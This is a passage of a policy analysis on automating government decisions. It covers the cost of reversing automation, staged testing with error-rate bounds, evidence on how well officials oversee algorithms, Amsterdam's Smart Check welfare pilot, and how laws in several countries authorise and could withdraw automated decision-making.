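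- Second degree: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known. The agency buys the best system on the market, and three years later a new kind of system does the same work at half the cost.
- Third degree: a better option was feasible and people knew enough to choose it, or a worthwhile switch is available now and nobody makes it. The agency's records staff warn that a system cannot export its files, a rival system can do so at the same price, and the agency buys the first one anyway.

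This makes an old system weak evidence of failure. Suppose the old system costs £3 million a year to run, while a replacement would cost £2 million a year to run plus £1.5 million a year for the purchase and the transfer of records. The agency does better to keep the old system. Liebowitz and Margolis apply the same reasoning to coordination. If ten agencies would all gain by changing format together, but each waits for the others, the failure is remediable only if somebody can organise the change for less than it is worth.

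Liebowitz and Margolis also consider the best-known evidence for lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, highly problematic. Arthur called the keyboard manifestly inefficient for modern typing, and the economic historian Paul David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that large avoidable losses give people a reason to look for a better arrangement. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, but add that less is known about other settings.

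Public administration is one of those other settings. If a council's software keeps losing a tenant's Housing Benefit claim, she cannot take the claim to a different council the way a shopper could take her order to another shop. Whoever claims that an agency is locked in still has to prove it, as with the Dutch traffic fines.

Any estimate of what a switch would cost or save has to include everyone it affects. Suppose switching to a better system would cost the agency £5 million and save claimants £8 million in lost payments, travel and legal fees. Liebowitz and Margolis count total social benefit, so by their definition keeping the old system would be a third-degree failure, even though the agency's own accounts would show a £5 million saving.

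Part of second-degree regret is avoidable too. An agency buying software in 2026 cannot know which system will be best in 2029, but it can be fairly sure that better ones will exist, so it can pay in advance for a way to leave. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agency will want to leave, and an export tool would then save it £2 million, the tool is worth about £400,000 when the agency buys the software. Declining to buy the tool for £50,000 would be a foreseeable error.

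### Where an agency ties itself down

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, predicted such effects in government in his 2016 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks*. He warned that algorithms would be hard to remove from legal decision-making because infrastructure is expensive to replace and gets people used to deciding in a particular way. He added that lost expertise is hard to recover. The essay offers reasoning and hypothetical examples but no measurements. Still, it describes a habit that a procurement file would not record. An official who has seen a risk score at the top of every file for five years may find it hard to judge a file without one, even after the contract for the score has expired.

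Cuéllar also observes that somebody has to tell a program what to maximise, and that the choice of analytical technique can settle political trade-offs without anyone discussing them. If a benefits agency sets its software to minimise overpayments, managers may later base staffing plans and performance targets on that aim. Revising those plans and targets would take much longer than changing the software setting, which might take an afternoon.

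The format of the data limits what anyone can later find out about a case. Suppose an old housing form gave tenants five lines to explain why they had moved, and the new form offers six codes instead because software handles them more easily. If a court later rules that tenants who fled violence should have been treated differently, the agency cannot find them, because their files contain only the code for "personal reasons". Paying someone to convert the files to another format would not recover answers that the agency never recorded. It would have to ask every tenant again, and some will have died or moved away.

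Connections to other systems create the nearest equivalent of Arthur's increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the connecting railways use it. Similarly, a government register becomes more valuable as more agencies that need the same facts use it. The Dutch tax assessment also sets a person's official income for other agencies. It is useful because so many of them rely on it, and it is hard to change for the same reason. If twelve agencies' systems read a system's output directly, replacing that system may mean altering the other twelve.

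An agency can reduce the problem with a shared interface, which translates the output into an agreed form. It can then replace the software behind the interface as long as the new software supplies the same fields. The fields themselves become harder to alter, much like the gauge, so the agencies need to choose them with care. (Systems shared between countries raise the same difficulty, with more governments to persuade.)

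Handing decisions to an AI system becomes harder to reverse once the savings have been spent elsewhere. Suppose that 200 officials decide claims at a cost of £8 million a year, and that a system and a small remaining staff can do the work for £3 million. The finance ministry moves £5 million a year from the agency's budget to hospitals. If the system then proves unreliable, the agency has to win back that £5 million a year from the hospitals, as well as find and train new officials. If the ministry had held the savings in reserve for the first two years, at least the money would still be available.

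A supplier can bind an agency by owning what the agency would need to replace it. Records are the obvious example, but the system's settings may matter as much. When a supplier's staff turn a statute into rules, thresholds and exceptions, they make hundreds of small decisions about what the law means. If the supplier owns the result, a new supplier or a team of officials has to interpret the statute again. The two versions will probably differ in places, so some people will receive different decisions only because the supplier was replaced.

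The law can also make automation harder to reverse. In January 2018 the parties in the Danish parliament agreed on seven principles for digital-ready legislation, and since July of that year ministries have had to assess new bills against them. The principles call for simple and clear rules, common definitions that let authorities reuse data, and provisions that make fully or partly automated case processing possible. They leave room for professional judgement where a case requires it.

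Common definitions are useful because a citizen need report their income only once if every authority defines it the same way. The binding effect comes from the criteria for eligibility. Suppose a law supports parents who are "in fact bringing up a child alone", and a digital-ready version instead supports parents registered at an address with no other adult. Software can apply the new test in seconds, but it will refuse a mother who is bringing up her child alone if her brother is registered at her address. To restore the old test, parliament would have to amend the law, and officials and courts would have to work out afresh what the old wording means, because no cases would have tested it in the meantime.

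A clear rule also makes an agency less dependent on any one system, because any competent supplier can program the rule and an official with a checklist can apply it by hand. Digital-ready legislation therefore commits a state more to objective criteria than to any particular system. Legislators who want to keep the option of individual judgement should check that the bill allows it, because changing the software later will not bring it back.

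### What temporary pressure leaves behind

A backlog or a budget crisis can push an authority into many of these commitments at once. The authority might intend to return to its old methods once the backlog has cleared. Peterson (2026) uses a formal model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* to examine how far a government would actually go back.

In the model, stronger pressure to modernise leads a government to send more of its decisions through AI-assisted review. Larger scale then requires more standardisation, because staff can examine only a limited number of doubtful cases. An office that can check 5,000 cases a year by hand could check half of 10,000 cases, but only 5% of 100,000. It then has to narrow the range of results that count as doubtful and decide the rest by fixed thresholds. Peterson worries more broadly that a later government acting in bad faith could learn these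 stable criteria and devise harmful measures that satisfy them. He therefore defines a level of standardisation above which the risk is too high.

The pressure then passes, and a government acting in good faith decides how much standardisation to undo. Peterson proves that, under certain conditions, it will undo some but stop short of the safe level. Suppose, for example, that restoring safety takes ten steps of repair, each worth £20 million. The first step costs £3 million, and each later step costs £3 million more than the one before. The government would take the sixth step, which costs £18 million, but not the seventh, which costs £21 million. If every step cost twice as much, it would stop after three.

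The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The scale of the system and its audit records stay as they are, so the government can repair it only by reducing standardisation.
- Each further step of repair costs at least as much as the one before, and repair is harder in a larger system.
- The first step is worth more than it costs.
- By the time the government reaches the safe level, the next bit of repair costs more than it could be worth.

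The last two assumptions nearly assume the result, since a government that stops when costs exceed benefits will stop short of a target beyond that point. The assumption of fixed scale also rules out the simplest remedy, sending fewer cases through the system. Peterson's explanation also conflicts with his formula. He writes that the political value of repair falls as standardisation is reduced, but in the formula each further reduction lowers the risk by more than the last, which strengthens the case for completing the repair. The theorem still holds because it requires only that costs rise steeply enough, but Peterson does not estimate how steeply they rise in any real agency.

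Peterson also leaves his predictions untested. He expects governments to keep audit trails after a crisis while only partly reducing standardisation, and to undo less where more is already installed. An auditor could check this where several offices adopted the same system during the same backlog. If Peterson is right, the offices that sent the most cases through the system should have returned the least to individual judgement once the backlog had cleared. The auditor would also need to find out whether those offices kept the system because they liked the results, since that would not show that they were unable to give it up.

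Even without a test, the model gives an authority under pressure a reason to limit the scale of an emergency expansion. The Emirates' two-year deadline for converting half of government services creates such pressure, although the government does not present the conversion as temporary. An authority with a backlog could use the system only for the existing queue and keep giving new claims to officials. It would then have less to dismantle later and would not have to rely on a future government to pay for the most expensive part of the repair.

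### How the Netherlands went back to paper ballots

The Netherlands has reversed one large public automation that looked permanent. By 2006 the great majority of Dutch voters used voting machines, most of them made by one company, Nedap. That October a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers demonstrated on national television that someone with brief access to a Nedap machine could replace its software and falsify the count. The group also showed that radio emissions from a machine could reveal how a person was voting. The government withdrew approval from a second make of machine over similar emissions only weeks before the November parliamentary election, and voters in Amsterdam used paper ballots and red pencils.

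In September 2007 an official commission recommended recording votes on paper again, and the government announced that it would withdraw the regulation it had used to approve voting machines. In May 2008 the government chose paper ballots marked by hand. The whole country voted that way in the European election of 2009, less than three years after the television programme.

Counting votes is not an administrative decision, because it does not settle an individual's case. Even so, the voting machines ought to have been hard to remove, because almost every municipality had them, one supplier dominated, and election staff had grown used to quick results. Arthur's model gives no reason to expect municipalities to leave such a system one at a time, and they did not. The national government withdrew approval for all the machines, so no municipality had to decide whether to go first. The campaigners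 had also made the defect easy to see, which removed some of the ambiguity that Pierson describes.

It also helped that the older method was still lawful and easy to learn. Dutch electoral law had kept the procedure for paper ballots. Voters needed no training to use a pencil, and polling staff could learn to count ballots in an evening. Each election starts afresh, so officials did not have to extract years of records from the machines, and no other agency depended on daily data from them. Municipalities accepted slower counts and had to find more people to count, but only on election days.

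A benefits agency has few of these advantages. Its claims run for years, its new decisions depend on old ones, and other agencies use the results every day. If it switched off its system, thousands of people might still need a decision that week. The Dutch case is therefore poor evidence that such an agency could go back as easily, but it is better evidence about what to preserve: a manual procedure that the law still allows, records that staff can read without the software, few connections to other systems, and one body with the power to end the system's use in every office at once.

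### Early choices ranked by cost of reversal

The table lists the choices from hardest to easiest to reverse. The order is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, and an authority should adjust it using its own figures. Cost here includes time and harm to the people affected as well as money.

| Rank | Early choice | What reversal requires | Precaution before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which facts and reasons to record | Asking people again; some answers are lost for good | Keep original applications and evidence alongside the codes |
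| 2 | Which other systems may use the output | Changing each connected system and correcting decisions that relied on the output | List every user and connect them through a shared interface |
| 3 | How far the law replaces judgement with fixed criteria | New legislation, then new guidance and case law | Let an official decide cases that the criteria do not fit |
| 4 | When to remove the savings from the budget | Winning the money back every year and rebuilding the staff | Hold the savings in reserve for an agreed period |
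| 5 | What the supplier owns | Paying for conversion and interpreting the rules again | Own the records and settings; test an export before signing |
| 6 | Thresholds, screen layouts and software versions | A technical change and new tests | Keep the previous version and a log of changes |

Records come first because no amount of money can later recover information that nobody collected. Connections rank above legislation because a parliament can amend its own law, whereas an agency that wants to change a widely used output has to persuade or compensate every user. That order could change in a country that uses the same statutory definitions across many laws, as Denmark aims to do, because amending one definition would affect many benefits at once. The supplier ranks fairly low on the assumption that the contract ends within a few years. If the contract runs for fifteen years, or if only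 one company can run the system, the supplier belongs near the top.

The table has no row for scale because scale makes nearly all the other choices harder to undo. If an agency discovers after 1,000 claims that it failed to ask a question, a small team can telephone the claimants. After a million claims, it probably has to leave most of the files as they are. An authority short of time can therefore launch with an imperfect screen layout or a provisional threshold, but it should postpone the launch if it has not yet settled what to record.

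## Setting the stages and the tests for moving between them

Once an authority has settled what to record, it can decide how much evidence it needs before giving the system more to do. For example, a national agency might make a million housing benefit decisions a year, using software that reads each claim and produces an award or a refusal. The agency would want to know when officials can safely stop checking the results.

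The agency has to define a serious error before it can count any. The definition might cover every decision that refuses someone who is entitled, pays someone who is not, or gets the award wrong by more than £20 a week. A misspelt street name would not count. The agency also needs a way to establish the right answer. An official's decision is not enough, because officials make mistakes. Two experienced officials can decide each test claim without seeing the system's result or each other's, and a third can settle any disagreement.

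### One benefit through four stages

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency records | What allows the next stage | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | An official who does not see the system's result | Both results, the evidence and the software version | Fewer serious errors than officials make on the same claims, with no group worse off | Repeated errors of one type (back to the developers) |
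| Recommendation | An official who sees the system's proposal | The proposal, the final decision, the time taken and the reason for any change | A serious error rate below the agreed limit when reviewers check the proposals blind | An error rate above the limit, or officials who miss most wrong proposals |
| Decision with human review of a sample | The system | Results of random checks; objections and their outcomes | A full year within the limit, and prompt answers to people who object | Two serious errors in a month's random sample of 500 |
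| Decision without routine human review | The system | Objections, and audits of closed claims | No further stage | Serious errors in an audit, or a rise in successful objections |

During shadow running, the agency compares the system's decisions with the officials'. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 claims, and reviewers find only the system wrong in 200, only the official wrong in 350 and both wrong in 50. The reviewers also need to check some of the 9,400 claims on which the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. If 1% of those 9,400 are wrong, that adds 94 errors to each side, for a total of 344 for the system and 494 for the officials. The agency could not tell which was more accurate from the 94% agreement rate alone.

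At the recommendation stage, the agency finds out what officials do when they can see the system's answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers who labelled images, recorded each worker's own choice before showing the AI's recommendation, which showed how far the advice changed the final answer. The agency can do the same for a random sample of claims. Doing it for every claim would use up the time the system was meant to save.

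When the system starts to decide, officials should check the claims that look odd. But the agency has to keep those results separate from the results of the random checks, because odd claims are not typical of the rest. In the last stage, objections reveal only some of the errors, so the agency still needs to audit closed claims occasionally, which doesn't delay anyone's payment.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

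Suppose officials check 3,000 claims drawn at random and find no serious error. The sample may simply have missed the errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n claims without a single error is

(1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that chance is about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher error rate. The limit is therefore about 0.1%, the same as for the 3,000 parking permits. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a good approximation of it. At a million decisions a year, an error rate of 0.1% means 1,000 serious errors a year. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 cases are too few to establish that.

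Small groups are much less well protected. Suppose that 1% of claimants live on houseboats and the system may misread their mooring fees. A random sample of 3,000 claims contains only about 30 of theirs. If all 30 are correct, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 9.5%. Houseboat residents make 10,000 of the million claims, so the system could get as many as 950 of their decisions wrong each year and still stay within the overall bound of 1,000 errors.

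Officials can test houseboat claims with far less work by drawing 3,000 of them directly, because a random sample of all claims would have to include 300,000 to contain that many. The 3,000 claims give the same 0.1% bound for that group, and 300 are enough for a bound of 1%. If a group makes only a few hundred claims a year, officials can check every one. At 45 minutes a claim, ten officials need about six weeks to check 3,000, so the agency cannot do this for every group. It has to choose the groups beforehand, and it cannot test a group that its records do not identify.

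A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 claims without an error. If the agency instead checks 20,000 claims and accepts up to 12 serious errors, it keeps the same protection against approving a system at the limit, and the better system's chance of passing rises to about 80%.

### Fixing the limits before the results arrive

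By the time the test results come in, the agency has usually paid for the system and may have promised the savings to the finance ministry. If the test finds serious errors, somebody will suggest that some of them were not serious. The agency can resist this pressure more easily if it published its definitions, limits and list of groups before the test, and if the person who rules on doubtful cases works outside the project. The limits should be stricter for decisions that the earlier sorting ranked as higher impact.

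The agency also has to set in advance how many times a system may take the test. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% passes the 3,000-claim test by luck one time in twenty. If the agency draws a new sample after every failure and changes nothing else, the same system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

An agency should need less evidence to step back than to move on. If it steps back without good cause, it pays officials for some unnecessary work, but if it carries on with a faulty system, people lose money or homes. Suppose that having officials decide every claim for a month costs £200,000, while a faulty system would do £2 million of harm in that month. Stepping back is then worthwhile as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, so the agency should not wait until it is 95% certain.

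Under the rule in the table, two serious errors in a monthly sample of 500 put officials back in charge while the agency investigates. A system at the 0.1% limit would produce two or more errors in about 9% of months, so two errors are good reason to investigate but do not prove that the system has exceeded the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, the rule causes a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate has jumped to 1%, officials have a 96% chance of noticing in the first month. After the system is moved back a stage, it should have to pass the original test again, since one month with few errors proves very little.

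### When the test starts again

A sample of claims is evidence about the software that decided them, under the law in force at the time. A new version of a language model may make different mistakes even if it makes fewer overall. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, sometimes in the middle of a test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used GPT-5 in a later experiment because GPT-4.5, the model in its first experiment, was being phased out. If a supplier replaces its model every three months and each test takes six weeks, an agency that tests every version would spend about half its time testing.

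Stored test claims make a restart quicker because the agency can run the new version on the 3,000 old claims and compare its answers with the old version's. If the two versions agree on 2,960, officials need to examine only the other 40. This works as long as the developers have not used those claims to tune the new version. The agency should also add some recent claims in case applicants' circumstances have changed. It can keep using the old version in the meantime if the supplier still provides it.

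A change in the law is harder to handle because the stored answers to the test claims may now be wrong. If parliament raises the limit on eligible rent, staff have to decide the affected test claims again before they can test the revised system. The old version cannot safely decide new claims of that type, so officials take those claims back until the revised system has passed.

### Whether officials catch the system's mistakes

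Having an official check the output does not remove the need for these tests. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such checks and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. They accept bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often replace a good answer with a worse one. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and lets both agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

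Green acknowledges some evidence on the other side. In Allegheny County, a technical fault made the child-welfare tool display wrong scores for a time, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They also had the details of the call and the family's records, which may be why they noticed. An official who sees only a form and a recommendation has less information for spotting a mistake.

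*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI advice affects people who do similar work. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, an American benefit that helps poor households buy food. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers fixed the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

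The unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, while those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. The caseworkers with these chatbots would have scored about 20 points higher by accepting every suggestion. Even when all the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although that comparison included only four easy questions.

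More experienced caseworkers did little better. Participants said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also took as long with the advice as without it, about 37 seconds a question.

These caseworkers advise applicants but cannot decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues point out that the government's own eligibility staff have more training and cover fewer programmes, so they might catch more errors. The participants also could not use policy manuals or the internet, but they were under no pressure to clear a backlog.

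Bias may be harder still to catch, because a discriminatory recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, participants followed the advice just as often whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it. In this experiment, correcting the system did more to reduce bias than relying on people to notice it.

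Green would therefore require agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and submit the evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. In a staged handover, the recommendation stage is the natural time to collect this evidence. If officials catch few errors, the agency cannot treat their approval as a safeguard and must rely on the system's accuracy. Whether the law requires an official to review a decision is a separate question.

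### What override rates show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials reject. It is easy to collect, and an extreme value is a useful warning. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends looking for officials who never override the system, who seem to override it at random, or who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the file.

Between the extremes, the override rate is a poor measure of how well an office catches errors. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and each overrides 30, a rate of 3%. The first overrides exactly the wrong ones and ends with no errors. The second overrides 30 correct ones, accepts all the wrong ones and ends with 60 errors.

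A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous, since officials may override less because the system has improved or because they have stopped reading. The rate can also change when the software stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The rate in the first three months may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the third year.

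A high override rate is not a sign of careful review either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service firms by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The paper warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better, and suggests measuring how often reviewers correct errors, how serious the remaining errors are, and what reviewers decide without the AI's advice.

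An agency can measure the first of these by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and holding back the resulting decisions until a supervisor has corrected any planted errors that officials missed. If officials spot 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency knows roughly how much protection they provide. Planted errors are especially useful when the system rarely makes mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, an official who handles 20 claims a day sees a serious error about once in 50 working days. That is too rare to measure how well she is checking, and perhaps too rare to keep her alert.

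### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare system in stages and then stopped it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigators to examine. Like the British Housing Benefit risk model, it did not decide who was entitled to benefits. But investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

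The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The developers chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a difficulty with this training data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

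The city then did something close to shadow running. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. It judged fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

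The Dutch fared worse on another measure. Of the Dutch applicants flagged by the model, 39.6% had done nothing to warrant it, compared with 33.3% of other flagged applicants. No adjustment can equalise all such measures if the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, so an agency has to choose its measure of fairness as well as its limits. Amsterdam chose the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

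It also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They too were biased, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. The developers then reweighted the training cases to reduce the model's bias against people with a non-Western nationality. That bias almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the change widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

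In 2023 the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the flagging threshold was too low because cases that needed investigation were much more common in the training data. The city could have corrected that by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

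The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Lighthouse Reports also dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), gives April to July. According to the entry, one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also received training and instructions not to trust the model too much. The entry still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages, two years after the pilot failed to confirm either.

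A pilot of this size could not have settled whether the model was biased. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of plus or minus about 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. But the city could not show that the model was fair either. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

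The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The reasoning about unequal consequences supports his decision to stop live use without waiting for proof of bias, particularly as the model had also failed to reduce investigations. The case for more research was stronger than the case for continuing live use, since the team could have gone back to testing the model without affecting applicants.

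### The cost of waiting

Stopping Smart Check put the caseworkers back in charge, though the city's analysis had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

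The same objection applies to staged testing in general. If officials get 3% of a million decisions a year seriously wrong and a system would get 1% wrong, each month of delay causes nearly 1,700 avoidable serious errors. A 0.1% limit on serious errors would keep the better system out permanently. The agency should therefore consider the officials' measured error rate when it sets the limit, unless the system's errors would be more harmful or harder to correct.

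A large advantage also takes less time to prove. In a sample of 500 claims, a system with a 1% error rate makes about five serious errors, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 2.1%, below the officials' 3%. Ten officials can check that many claims in a week. The agency needs the much larger samples when the system is only slightly better than officials, and then a delay does claimants little harm. Testing takes longer for small groups of claimants, but the agency can keep their claims with officials while it moves the rest to the next stage.

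This answers the objection about delay better than the one about bias. A city that finds that its caseworkers wrongly flag too many women should correct that whether or not it ever uses a model. It could have a second official screen a random sample of applications without seeing the first official's choice, and compare the results for men and women. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check from the start, and one said they had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

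An agency can also begin with tasks where a mistake by the system is less likely to hurt anyone. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Since July 2025 Amsterdam has used software to select qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* states that an official always makes the final decision. If the software overlooks someone who qualifies, that person still depends on the official to notice, so the unselected requests need blind random checks too.

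## Writing the legal authority so that it can be withdrawn

How firmly a limit on errors binds an agency depends on the document that contains it. If the limit is in the agency's own test plan, the manager who wrote the plan can raise it the week after the system fails, whereas only the legislature can raise a limit set in a statute. The legal text also determines who can stop the system and how easily the agency can give it new work, so whoever drafts the permission should also consider how it could be withdrawn.

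The drafter has to settle who legally makes the decision, what kind of text grants the power, which decisions it covers, who may suspend it and when it ends. Existing laws define fairly thoroughly which decisions are covered. Most contain much less about suspension, and few set an end date.

### The decision-maker in law

When software refuses a claim, the claimant needs someone to appeal against, and the tribunal needs someone it can order to decide again. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats a computer's decision as a decision by the head of the department.

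Without such a provision, a court may find that a computer-generated letter does not record a legal decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. He paid the sum it named, and the office then told him the letter was a mistake. The Full Federal Court held by two to one that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

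The problem may be smaller in civil-law countries such as Spain and France. Bello y Villarino, in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, points out that the public body there is responsible for a decision, whichever official or machine produced it. He adds that rules on the burden of proof, and courts' deference to the state, could still make it hard to question how the machine produced the decision. Austria's general procedure law, by contrast, requires a human to approve each decision, which rules out full automation, according to a ministerial draft published by Parlament Österreich.

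Naming an organ does not ensure that any person feels responsible. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost between officials and a system. They argue that ethics sinks result from design choices, so an institution can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability. A statute could do this by naming a post, such as the head of the housing benefit agency, whose holder must explain the system's errors to parliament.

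### The text that grants the power

An internal instruction is the quickest way to authorise or end a handover, but it provides the weakest legal authority. If a statute requires an official to decide, a manager's instruction cannot change that, and every automated decision may be open to challenge. Canada's directive is firmer because it binds whole departments, but the Treasury Board can amend it without a vote in parliament.

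Germany requires more. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a vague legal term, such as "suitable", fits the facts. The provision can be a statute, a regulation or a by-law, but an internal instruction is not enough.

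One such permission, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional public broadcasters automate notices about the broadcasting fee. The provision is part of a treaty between the sixteen German states, so all of them must agree to change it. The broadcasters can still stop using the software at any time, because the provision uses the word "may". If it used "must", they would have to continue until the states agreed to change it.

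German tax and social law leave more to the agencies. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that the agency decides whether to automate fully, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A tax office can therefore return to manual decisions or expand automation without parliament's approval.

The federal interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) has drafted a law on AI in migration administration, a more contentious field. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would amend the Asylum Act. The ministry expects the administration to face no compliance costs. A member of parliament could reasonably ask who would then pay for testing the software and for keeping staff who can work without it.

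### Which decisions it covers

The German rule protects individual judgement by keeping whole types of decision out of full automation. If a law lets officials waive repayment of an overpaid benefit in cases of hardship, Section 35a would not allow software to make that decision, even if most cases were simple.

In Finland, by contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act has since May 2023 allowed an authority to automate a case if it needs no individual judgement or if an official has already made that judgement. An official could, for example, assess hardship and leave the software to calculate and issue the decision. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes a language model that works out its own answer. The authority must also publish a decision to start using each system, so it has a specific document to withdraw later.

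Even a narrow class will include people whose circumstances the drafters did not foresee. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a German state parliament, required authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. This protects a tenant only if the form has space for those facts. Bello y Villarino would go further and let people challenge the tests used to approve the system, as well as its decision in their own case.

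### How the laws compare

| Law | What permits full automation | Which decisions | What the person affected can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A legal provision for that kind of decision | Those without discretion or a margin of judgement | The usual rights to object and go to court |
| Finland, 2023 rules | A general statute and a published decision on each system | Those that need no individual judgement, or where an official has supplied it | Notice of the automation, and review by an official |
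| EU, Article 22 GDPR | For public bodies, usually an EU or national law with safeguards | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Safeguards in the authorising law |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A general permission under data protection law | Most, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
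| Australia | Provisions in individual statutes | Varies by statute | The usual rights of review |

None of these laws sets a date on which the power to automate expires.

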